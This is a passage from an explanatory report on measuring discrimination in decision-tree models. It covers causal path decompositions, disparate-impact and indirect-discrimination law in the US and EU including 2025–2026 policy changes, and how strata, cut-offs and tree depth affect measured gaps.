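$$\text{NDE}=\sum_e\bigl(P(+\mid e,m)-P(+\mid e,f)\bigr)\,P(e\mid f).$$

For the invented university, the natural direct effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. The second formula is identical to the unexplained part with men's rates as the reference. Causal analysis therefore uses the same arithmetic but adds the conditions under which the result measures how the decision-makers treated women. Kruskal's objection is that Berkeley may not have met those conditions. Like the other averages, the natural direct effect can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women.

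Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, extend this to graphs that also contain common causes, with values $z$. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up to the total gap $D$, their division is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct}&=\sum_{z,e}\bigl(P(+\mid m,e,z)-P(+\mid f,e,z)\bigr)\,P(e\mid f,z)\,P(z\mid f),\\
\text{indirect}&=\sum_{z,e}P(+\mid m,e,z)\,\bigl(P(e\mid m,z)-P(e\mid f,z)\bigr)\,P(z\mid f),\\
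\text{spurious}&=\sum_{z,e}P(+\mid m,e,z)\,P(e\mid m,z)\,\bigl(P(z\mid m)-P(z\mid f)\bigr).
\end{aligned}
$$

The calculation starts with the women as they are and first gives them the men's treatment, then the mediators that men with the same background would have, and finally the men's background. In the university example, the three parts are 10, 12 and 0 points. The last part, the spurious one, is zero because nothing in the example causes an applicant's sex. Other protected attributes can have causes that also affect the outcome; *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives birthplace as an example.

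An example by Zhang and Bareinboim shows why the spurious part of a disparity should be reported separately. A company hires everyone with a good education and nobody else. Education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near places of worship. The simulated hiring gap between believers and non-believers is 100 points, yet the natural direct and indirect effects are both close to zero, because neither religion nor address influences the company. The whole gap is spurious because education affects both religion and hiring. A tree describes this company correctly if it splits on education rather than address.

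In another of their simulations, the total gap is 35.2 points, of which 23.1 are spurious, 7.5 direct and 4.6 indirect. Stopping direct discrimination would leave a gap of 27.7 points. In a third simulation, direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each work in opposite directions and cancel, leaving a total gap of less than 1 point.

The part of a gap that Zhang and Bareinboim call "spurious" may still be harmful. In their account, redlining can work through the common causes that produce this part. Their division of the gap shows how it arises, but not whether it is acceptable.

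### Deciding which paths are acceptable

The natural direct effect measures only the direct arrow from group to decision, so a test based on it permits every indirect path. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) let the analyst choose which indirect paths to permit. They call an attribute *resolving* if the group influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory, and they cite the explanatory attributes of Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders as a related idea outside causal analysis. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path runs from the group to the prediction without passing through a resolving attribute. If department choice is resolving in the Berkeley admissions example, only the direct arrow from gender to admission can count as unresolved discrimination.

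This definition suits a sceptic, who treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues pair it with a benevolent view, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The two views differ only on attributes that nobody has classified. For example, if nobody has classified weekly hours, a sceptic counts a gap that runs through hours as discrimination, but a benevolent analyst does not.

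To test for *proxy discrimination*, they imagine setting the proxy to different values by intervention, written $do(P=p)$, and require the predictions to keep the same distribution:

$$P(\hat y\mid do(P=p))=P(\hat y\mid do(P=p')).$$

Intervening on a variable, for example by changing the name on a résumé, differs from comparing people who happen to have different values of it. People called Emily and Lakisha may also differ in schooling, so a gap in their acceptance rates may not be due to their names. Names are easier to change than race or sex, which is partly why Kilbertus and colleagues separate a protected attribute from its proxies.

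One of their results is directly relevant to group-blind trees. Suppose education is a resolving variable and a lender also looks at past salary, which depends on education but is 4,000 dollars lower for a woman than for an equally educated man. A linear model that takes sex as an input can add the 4,000 dollars back and use the rest of the salary information. A group-blind model has no general way to do this. In their linear example, it has to drop past salary, including the part that reflects education. Leaving sex out of a model therefore makes it harder to remove only the unfair part of an attribute.

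Like the conditional score, the definition does not depend on where a model's rates came from. If programme is a resolving variable, the programme-only tree has no unresolved discrimination, even though its leaf rates contain 3.6 points of bias.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on recorded data can always detect unresolved discrimination. They construct two worlds with identical recorded data and the same best predictor. The group influences the outcome only through a resolving attribute in the first world and directly in the second, and the predictor has unresolved discrimination only in the second. This match requires effects to cancel exactly, which may be rare in nature, but they point out that people who design predictors often aim for cancellation.

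Classifying whole attributes can be too coarse, because one attribute may lie on both fair and unfair paths. *Path-specific fairness* is therefore assessed separately for each path. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses the example of university admissions, where the test changes an applicant's race only along a chosen path, such as the one through test scores, and leaves everything else as it was. The decision is fair with respect to that path if the change makes no difference on average among comparable applicants.

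Nabi and Shpitser consider a construction agency where sex can affect hiring in three ways: directly, through the number of children an applicant has, and through a strength test. They regard the first two paths as unfair and the third as reasonable. The strength test would also be unfair for an accounting job, so they let people who know the field decide which paths are fair.

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows. Suppose the agency takes 3 points off a woman's score, takes off 2 more for each child, and adds 0.4 for each point on the test. If women have half a child more than men on average and score 10 points lower on the test, the paths cost them 3, 1 and 4 points. Of the 8-point gap in scores, 4 points are unfair. (This leaves out any effect of having children on strength.)

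The two main proposals for removing those 4 points differ in how they treat individual applicants. Nabi and Shpitser fit a model in which the unfair effect is close to zero. For a new applicant, they then average over the attributes that came from the unfair world, which here include her own test result. Chiappa (*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, 2018) instead corrects each person's values along the unfair paths and keeps the rest. A woman would get her 3 points back, plus 1 for the average effect of sex on the number of children, and her own test result would still count. Chiappa's method seems better for a job that needs strength, though it depends more on having the right equations.

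Nabi and Shpitser also tried their method with BART, which combines many regression trees, on records of defendants in Florida. They treated prior convictions as a fair reason for predicting reoffending and the direct path from race as unfair. Without correction, changing race from white to African-American multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they kept only sets of trees for which this factor was between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out instead lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

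For the Adult data, they draw a graph in which the path from sex through marital status to income is unfair, while occupation, working hours and education are allowed to transmit a difference. This agrees with Žliobaitė and colleagues' doubts about relationship status. However, they also count this path as unfair where marital status affects income by changing a person's hours. A tree that splits on hours cannot separate this effect from other differences in hours, because people who work 30 hours for different reasons follow the same branch.

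### Business necessity as a choice of paths

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, connect the choice of paths to *business necessity*, the legal idea that an employer may use an attribute that matters for the job even if it disadvantages a group. They argue that statistical parity and *predictive parity*, often presented as rival standards, are the two ends of one scale. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Decisions should satisfy statistical parity if no path is necessary and predictive parity if every path is, though most real cases fall somewhere between.

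Plečko and Bareinboim's earlier *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) measures how much of a gap comes from mechanisms outside business necessity. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) relates the choice of whether to allow a path to the accuracy a model loses without it. *Mind the Gap* distinguishes two strengths of necessity, which matters for trees because leaf labels can enlarge a gap. Under *weak* necessity, decisions may reproduce the difference that a path produces in real outcomes. Under *strong* necessity, they may also amplify it. In the example where PhDs are 10 percentage points more common among men, weak necessity permits the 5-point gap in scores, but only strong necessity permits the 10-point gap that results from applying a cut-off to those scores.

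*PopResume* (2026) applies a similar division to hiring. It sorts the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies, then computes a separate indirect effect for each group. Because either group can influence the other, the result depends on which the analyst changes first, so the method averages the results from both orders.

In the latest work in this line, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), a language model fills in the education, employment and salary of synthetic job applicants. The paper's rule for causal paths applies more widely. The analyst lists the attributes that count as business necessities and permits a path if it passes through at least one of them. If only education is listed, sex may influence salary through education, including through education's effect on employment, but not directly or through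 employment alone.

Not every list allows the analyst to calculate the permitted effect from data. According to Okanović and colleagues, the effect can always be calculated if, for each attribute on the list, the list also includes every direct cause that the group influences. In their example, a list containing only education meets this condition, but one containing only employment does not, because sex influences education, which in turn influences employment. An analyst who wants to accept employment but not education needs stronger assumptions.

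### Is the direct path the only unfair one?

Most causal studies that mention Berkeley treat the direct path from sex to admission as unfair and the path through department choice as fair. Bhadane and colleagues note that this is an assumption and that others have criticized it. Department choice may itself reflect unfair treatment, because schools may steer girls away from mathematics or women may avoid a department that has treated women badly. Bickel and colleagues thought that biases in society led to the pattern of applications.

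Suppose half of the women who apply to medicine at the invented university would have chosen computer science if their schools had not discouraged them. Without that discouragement, 40% of women would apply to medicine instead of 80%. At the reference rates of 20% and 40%, the university would accept 32% of women and 36% of men. Of the 12 percentage points that programme choice explains, 8 would come from the schools' discouragement and 4 from other differences between men's and women's choices.

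A split on programme cannot separate the 8 points from the 4, since women who were steered into medicine end up in the same leaf as women who always wanted to study it. A path-specific analysis could separate them, but only with data on the steering. Under the rule of Okanović and colleagues, accepting programme choice also permits the path from sex through steering to programme, because that path contains an accepted attribute. Their condition for calculating the effect also requires steering itself to be on the list of accepted attributes. Few people would want to call steering a business necessity, but under this condition the analyst at least has to consider whether it is one.

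Prior convictions have the same problem. Nabi and Shpitser treat them as fair for illustration, but if the police search one group more often, its members will have more convictions for the same behaviour. A model with no direct effect of race would still reproduce that difference in its predictions.

The usual reply is that a test of discrimination must concern someone's conduct, and an admissions committee only chooses among applicants; it does not run the schools. To close the 12-point gap, the university's committees would have to accept 32% of women and 20% of men in medicine, and 52% of women and 40% of men in computer science, even though the male and female applicants are equally able. The rejected men could reasonably complain, and the schools would not change.

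Department choice is a good defence of the admissions committees, whose conduct Bickel and colleagues set out to examine, but a weaker defence of the university. A university decides how many places each programme has, how it recruits, and how its departments treat the women who enrol, all of which can influence who applies and who gets in.

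## What law and policy accept as a justification

If a rejected applicant sued the invented university, a court would decide whether programme choice justified the gap. Legislators rarely list acceptable reasons in advance. In the United States and the European Union, they have written legal tests that courts apply to one practice at a time, so an attribute can be explanatory for one job and not for another. A strength test, for example, suits construction work but not accounting. The employer or lender picks the attribute first and has to defend it only if someone shows that it disadvantages a group.

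### Disparate impact in three steps

US lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of their group, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule excludes one group more often without good reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway.

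In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, sets out the procedure in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
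3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

The first step starts from the total gap, often given as a ratio. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a ratio of 46%, which is far below four-fifths.

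In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required workers to identify the specific practice responsible for a gap, not just show that the gap existed. The workers, at an Alaskan salmon cannery, had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. Every test in a decision tree is open to inspection, which should help a claimant identify the practice. But in the credit example, the balance requirement can add half of the gap in one tree and nothing in an equivalent tree with the tests in another order, so a lender could present whichever version suited it. The 1991 amendments let a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and a claimant could argue that a tree is such a process.

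The second step depends on what the tree predicts. High information gain shows that an attribute is associated with the recorded outcome. If the records are past hiring decisions, the association may reflect only earlier managers' preferences, whereas the standard in *Griggs* was job performance. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a London medical school that used to reject applications with language mistakes. A screening system built on those decisions learned to associate birthplace and address with rejection, and kept doing so after non-native speakers' English had improved. The school might have defended a language test as necessary, but an address does not measure English ability.

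In an invented example, an employer's tree rejects everyone with a criminal conviction, and 30% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. The pass rates are 70% and 90%, a ratio of 78%, just under four-fifths. The employer then needs evidence that convictions predict something like theft at work. Even if the employer has that evidence, the claimant can propose splitting instead on convictions from the last five years, which 12% of black applicants and 5% of white applicants have, raising the ratio to 93%. If the new tree predicts theft as well as the old one, the employer has to adopt it or lose the case. If older convictions add a little accuracy, the two sides will argue over what "equally effective" means.

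A lender that splits on postcode is more open to challenge at the third step, because postcode usually stands in for something else. A lender interested in property prices can use the price of the property itself. If postcode still adds accuracy after that, the gain needs an explanation, since it may come from the redlining effect.

### Objective justification in EU law

EU directives use the term *indirect discrimination* for an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Žliobaitė gives the example of a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity, which excludes visually impaired people who cannot get one. Such a criterion is lawful if it has an *objective justification*, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Checking identity is a legitimate aim and a licence is an appropriate way to do it,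 but requiring a licence isn't necessary because a passport also proves identity.

Žliobaitė checks for *direct discrimination*, the EU counterpart of disparate treatment, with a twin test, which requires that people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same prediction. Every group-blind tree passes this test, so a legal argument about such a tree will usually concern indirect discrimination.

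*CHEZ* (2015) resembles a split on postcode because it concerned the treatment of a whole district. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere, because, it said, people were tampering with them. Every resident of the district had the same trouble reading the meter, and the woman who complained was not Roma. The EU's Court of Justice accepted preventing fraud as a legitimate aim, but left the Bulgarian court to decide whether a less harmful method would have worked and whether the burden on residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

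A European lender that splits on postcode would face the same questions. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove the split is necessary, whereas in the United States the claimant has to find the alternative. The three American steps also have no separate stage for weighing benefit against harm. An employer whose tree splits on criminal record would have to meet the EU test if convictions were more common in one ethnic group. It would also need legal authority to process the records, because EU data-protection law restricts their use.

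Objective justification may not be available for some stand-ins. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. By similar reasoning, a court might treat a tree's split on "husband" as a split on sex.

### US law since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). It directs federal agencies to give enforcement a low priority. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it also directs the attorney general to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. An executive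 order cannot repeal a statute, so its effects differ from one area of law to another.

**Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, removed the "effects test" from the credit regulations and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The test had been in the regulations since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

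**Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out its own procedure for disparate-impact claims in 2013. In January 2026, it proposed to remove that procedure and leave the matter to the courts. Removal would not end such claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them. In August 2026, HUD also proposed changing its Title VI rules, modelled on a change that the Justice Department completed in December 2025. Repeal matters more under Title VI because, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private claimants could sue under that law only over intentional discrimination, and only agencies could act against unintended effects.

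**Employment.** In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the existing federal hiring guidelines unconstitutional and proposed a narrower reading of each step. Claimants would need strong proof that the practice itself caused the gap. Employers would have to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Any alternative would have to be just as effective and no more costly.

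The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since taken further steps:

- In July, it voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their staff by sex, race and job category, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Such counts can help to reveal a gap in the first place.
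- On 28 October, it voted 2–1 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Colvin (2026) in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The withdrawal took effect at once, but the EEOC notes that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted in response to the guidance.
- It has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

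These actions do not bind the courts. CBS News notes that the June opinion lacks the weight of a court ruling but will probably make claims filed with the EEOC harder to win. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) warns employers that they follow the opinion at their own risk. A worker rejected because of the conviction split could therefore still sue under Title VII, but can expect less help from the federal government.

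State law provides another route. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil-rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). In 2024, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers who use AI in hiring from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, effective January 2026. State rules may also be challenged, because the 2025 order directs the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides them.

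### Arguments for and against the changes

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven feared a lawsuit, so it discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this broke Title VII, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office takes the city's behaviour as proof of the pressure on employers, though the ruling could also be read as proof that the law already prevents such decisions.

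The Office adds that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that defending a requirement can be expensive. An employer following the 1978 guidelines must document 34 "essential" items to show statistically that a test predicts performance. HUD similarly objects that organizations receiving its funds have to investigate effects they may not know about, under rules that seem both to forbid and to require attention to race.

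The National Women's Law Center replies that the law prohibits unjustified practices, not gaps between groups. An employer can keep a requirement that predicts good work, unless an alternative would meet its needs with less harm. Dropping a pointless requirement helps everyone it excluded. A credit check, for example, can keep people of any race out of a job that has nothing to do with credit. The Center also objects to the Office's use of precedent. Congress rejected part of *Wards Cove* in 1991, and *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), on which the Office relies heavily, was about voting rights.

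The Office's point about incentives has some force, because an employer who can't tell in advance what a court will consider necessary has a reason to aim for equal numbers. For decision trees, however, its proposed standard would leave little to examine. A greedy learner chooses only attributes that help to predict the recorded outcome, so an employer could offer a plausible rationale for nearly any split. The Office would keep disparate impact as a way to expose hidden intent, but the university's programme-only tree carries forward 3.6 points of past bias without anyone intending it. Supporters of the changes think that a law against discrimination should not cover such cases, while opponents want it to.

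### Tainted variables in pay cases

Legislators usually don't list acceptable reasons for a disparity, but they have for pay. The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 permits differences due to seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or any other factor besides sex. Employers often add job grade to the statistical analysis, since men and women in the same grade may earn the same. But if the employer promoted men more readily, grade is itself a result of discrimination, and lawyers call it a *tainted variable*.

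The hypothetical firm with 100 men and 100 women shows that a tainted variable can hide an entire pay gap. Half of each group is skilled. The firm promoted all the skilled staff and half of the unskilled men, so 75 men and 50 women are senior. If senior staff earn $60,000 and junior staff $40,000, men average $55,000 and women $50,000. Grade explains the whole gap, so a tree that predicts pay from grade has a conditional score of zero. But if the firm had promoted only skilled staff, both groups would average $50,000.

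Leaving grade out can also be wrong, because senior staff may do harder work. US courts have treated whether to control for such a variable as a question of evidence. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), a federal appeals court accepted academic rank as a control because the women suing had not shown that the university awarded rank unfairly. An analyst can look for evidence of unfairness by analyzing promotions before analyzing pay. The hypothetical firm's promotions would be a good reason not to accept grade as explanatory.

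The EU's Court of Justice has set different burdens of proof for different attributes. In *Cadman* (2006), it held that an employer does not normally have to justify paying more for longer service, unless a worker provides evidence that raises serious doubts. It was stricter in *Enderby* (1993), where speech therapists, who were mostly women, earned less than pharmacists. The employer argued that it had negotiated the two pay scales separately and that neither discriminated by sex, but the court did not accept this as sufficient to justify the gap. Similarly, a tree that splits on occupation would need a better defence than that it treats men and women equally within each leaf.

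### Included-variable bias and adjusting for risk

Holding constant an attribute that the decision-maker had no good reason to use removes the gap a comparison was supposed to measure. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this *included-variable bias*, the opposite of the error analysts usually worry about, which is leaving out a relevant attribute. He therefore recommends controlling only for attributes with a plausible business justification.

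Suppose a lender approves everyone in the south of a city and nobody in the north. If 80% of minority applicants and 20% of the others live in the north, the lender approves 20% of minority applicants and 80% of the others. Controlling for postcode removes this 60-point gap. But if 10% of borrowers in each area would default, the lender has no reason to treat applicants differently by postcode.

Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff and Goel (2018) developed this idea into a method in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They first use all the available attributes $x$ to estimate the risk that the decision is meant to address, such as default:

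$$r(x)=P(\text{default}\mid x).$$

They then compare the groups' decisions among people with the same estimated risk, without any further controls:

$$g(r)=P(\hat y=+\mid r,m)-P(\hat y=+\mid r,f).$$

The last step is to check how far unrecorded information could change the result. Estimated risk becomes the only explanatory attribute, and postcode or criminal record counts only as far as it predicts risk. In the example, everyone has a risk of 10%, so the adjustment leaves the whole 60-point disparity unexplained.

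The four researchers applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. The decision was whether to frisk the person, and the risk was that the person was carrying a weapon. They found that conventional regressions, which control for many attributes directly, could give misleading results.

The method needs a clear purpose and a trustworthy record of outcomes. A lender can define default, but it does not observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the recorded outcome is rearrest and the police search one group more often, the estimated risk will be too high for that group and will explain too much of the disparity. The university's records are even less suitable because they contain the interviewers' decisions but not how well any applicant would have done on the course.

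### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, start from the practice of European courts, which have not settled on a fixed threshold for a gap and judge much by context. They propose a standard statistic for judges to consider, *conditional demographic disparity*. Within each stratum, it compares the disadvantaged group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted:

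$$d(e)=P(f\mid y=-,\,e)-P(f\mid y=+,\,e).$$

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify software combines the strata by averaging these differences, weighted by stratum size:

$$\text{CDD}=\sum_e P(e)\,d(e).$$

The paper ties the measure to cases such as *Seymour-Smith* (1999), in which the Court of Justice recommended looking at both the people who could satisfy a requirement and those who could not. Looking only at the people a rule excludes can mislead, because the group that makes up most of them may also make up most of the people the rule admits.

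At the university, women are 58% of all rejected applicants and 32% of those accepted, a disparity of 26 points. Within medicine, the shares are 82% and 71%, and within computer science, 23% and 16%. The weighted average of the disparities within the two fields is 8.9 points.

A short derivation connects this measure to the ordinary gap $g(e)$. If $\pi$ is men's share of a stratum and $a$ is its acceptance rate, then

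$$d(e)=g(e)\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{a(1-a)}.$$

Within a stratum, the two measures therefore have the same sign and reach zero together, but their sizes can differ. The university's 10-point gap becomes 11.3 points in medicine and 6.5 in computer science. The disparity measure is also less sensitive when one group is small. If women were 2% of applicants and had a 10% chance of acceptance against 50% for men, the gap would be 40 points but the disparity only about 3.

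A more serious objection is that whoever chooses the conditioning attributes can choose the result. In the constructed example, two departments both admit women at rates 8 points below those of equally prepared men. The disparity is 8.7 points with no conditioning, 11.5 points after conditioning on preparation, and zero after conditioning on department, which is the attribute a university defending itself would choose.

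Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to judges, who are at least independent of the university. But a judge can condition only on attributes that someone recorded, and the defendant usually holds the records. If the parties had to justify each attribute before anyone calculated its effect, it would be harder for either side to choose one because it produces the result they want.

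## How tree size, cut-offs and small groups change the measured gap

Two trees that make the same decision for each applicant have the same total gap and conditional score, even if their tests are in a different order, because both measures depend only on who gets which decision. Reordering the tests can still change how much of the gap each test adds.

Such equivalent trees are common. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) collected all the small trees that performed close to the best possible on records of reoffending. They found about 12,800 trees but only about 2,100 different decision rules, so an analyst who counts how many good trees have a small gap would count some rules several times.

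Two trees that agree on complete records can still have different gaps when data are missing, especially if one group's records have more blanks. For example, a bank that refuses everyone with an existing loan doesn't need to know their account balance. But if its tree tests the balance first and the figure is missing, the tree stops there, and the bank has to handle the application some other way.

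### Gaps that cancel in the average

Lemma 3 in Liu and colleagues' paper shows that a gap can appear or disappear when an analyst divides a stratum into subsets or merges them. In their most extreme case, half the women and half the men succeed, so there is no gap. A split then puts the successful women and the unsuccessful men in one subset and everyone else in the other, which produces gaps of 100 points in opposite directions.

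Merging subsets can also create a gap. Under the formulas of Liu and colleagues, 60 of 200 women and 30 of 100 men could succeed in one subset, and 3 of 100 women and 3 of 200 men in another. The gaps are zero and 1.5 percentage points. In the merged data, 21% of women and 11% of men succeed, because a larger share of the women are in the subset with the higher success rate. They conclude that an auditor has to measure the gap across a whole stratum, not in the pieces a tree divides it into.

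Even then, the average over strata can mislead. In their example with two employment sectors and no overall gap, women lead by 22 points in one sector, which has 62 people, and men lead by 24 points in the other, which has 63. The conditional score, taken here as women's rate minus men's, is

$$S=\frac{62}{125}\times 21.9-\frac{63}{125}\times 23.8\approx -1.1\text{ points}.$$

Liu and colleagues use a limit of 5 points in their experiments. These data would pass, although the gap in each sector is more than four times the limit.

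Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, would give 22.9 points. This stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling, including those due to chance. If every stratum had 25 men and 25 women, all with a 30% chance of success, the average gap size would be about 10 points from chance alone.

In real data, an average can hide a large gap in one stratum. The decision tree that Liu and colleagues trained on the Adult records had a slightly lower conditional score than the records (15 points against 17), but the largest gap in any stratum rose from 29 points to 56. The stratum with the 56-point gap contained nearly 4,900 people, about 10% of the total, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the leaf labels turned moderate differences in rates into a yes or a no.

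The Canadian census results are more extreme. The score fell from 23 points in the records to 14 in the tree's predictions, while the largest gap rose from 34 points to 99, in a stratum of about 138,000 people. Strata with gaps above the limit contained 41% of the population and had an average gap of 93 points. If all those gaps had favoured the same group, they would have produced a score of about 38 points. Either some of them cancelled each other out, or the published figures combine gaps for different protected attributes.

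### More explanatory attributes, smaller strata

The conditional score falls as an analyst accepts more attributes as explanatory. Part of this fall can occur because Liu and colleagues set the gap to zero in any stratum with only one group. Complete segregation therefore counts as fair. For example, if every woman applied to medicine and every man to computer science, and the university accepted 10% of the women and 50% of the men, the total gap would be 40 percentage points but the conditional score would be zero.

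Attributes that explain nothing can lower the score in the same way. Suppose men have a 20-point advantage everywhere and make up two thirds of the data. An analyst adds attributes unrelated to sex or the outcome until each stratum contains two people. Five in nine strata then contain only one sex,

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac59,$$

and count as zero. The expected score drops from 20 points to about 9, although the extra attributes have justified nothing.

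An auditor can avoid this by averaging only over strata that contain both groups and reporting how many people the average leaves out. If 60% of people are in one-sex strata and the gap elsewhere is 20 points, reporting "20 points among the 40% we could compare" is more informative than reporting a score of 8.

Small strata can also produce very large gaps, as Liu and colleagues warn. For the German credit records, they list 18 yes-or-no explanatory attributes, which allow 262,144 combinations for 1,000 people. The largest gap was 100 points, in a stratum of five where the bank had approved all three members of one group and refused both members of the other. Approving three of the five at random would produce this result one time in ten. In the reoffending data, the largest gap was 78 points, in a stratum of 11 where a risk-scoring program flagged seven of nine African-American defendants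 and neither of the other two. Flagging seven of the 11 at random would leave those two unflagged about 11% of the time.

### Coarse cut-offs

Wide categories keep strata large, but people in the same category can still differ. Liu and colleagues split weekly hours only once, at 30. Suppose the people who work more than 30 hours are distributed as follows, and that men and women who work the same hours are equally likely to have a high income.

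| Weekly hours | Share of men | Share of women | High-income rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–45 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Over 45 | 50% | 20% | 60% |

In the "over 30" category, 40% of men and 28% of women have high incomes. An auditor using this category would report an unexplained gap of 12 points, but a second cut-off at 45 hours would explain all of it. A coarse category can also hide a gap. If employers paid women less for the same hours, but women in the category worked longer than men, the two differences could cancel out.

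A mismatch between the tree's cut-offs and the auditor's can also create a measured gap. Within the auditor's "over 30" hours category, a tree that predicts a high income for everyone working more than 45 hours selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The gap is 30 points, even though the tree uses only an explanatory attribute. Lemma 5 guarantees a zero score only if the strata are at least as fine as the tree's splits.

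To test how coarse categories affect an audit, Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, added an error to a model's predictions for everyone under 25 in the Adult data. When ages were grouped by decade, the audit located the change in error at 35 instead of 25, because one group included both affected and unaffected people.

Geographical boundaries raise the same difficulty. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that location-based fairness measures depend on how an analyst divides the map, and that people can exploit this to get the result they want. Lenders and auditors have less opportunity to do this if they fix the categories before seeing the outcomes.

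### Deeper and shallower trees

A tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf. The simulated university, with bias in both programme and sex, shows that the gap need not rise or fall steadily with depth. As before, 80% of women and 20% of men apply to medicine, and the learner sees test scores and programme but not sex. Choosing splits by information gain gives these trees:

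| Depth | Applicants the tree accepts | Men | Women | Gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone scoring above 55 | 45% | 45% | 0 points | 15% |
| 2 | Computer science, above 55 | 36% | 9% | 27 points | 9.5% |
| 3 | Computer science, above 55; medicine, above 85 | 39% | 21% | 18 points | 2% |

The first test does not use programme, so it treats men and women alike. The second separates the programmes but rejects all applicants to medicine. The third admits the strongest medicine applicants and reduces the gap. Further splits change the rates in some leaves but do not change any decisions.

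Pruning the deepest tree by one level would therefore widen the gap by 9 points, and pruning another level would close it. If programme and test score are explanatory, all three trees have a conditional score of zero, so the score would not show these changes. The tree with no gap is not necessarily the fairest, because programme choice legitimately explains 12 points under Žliobaitė and colleagues' reference rates.

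### Why simple rules can disadvantage a group

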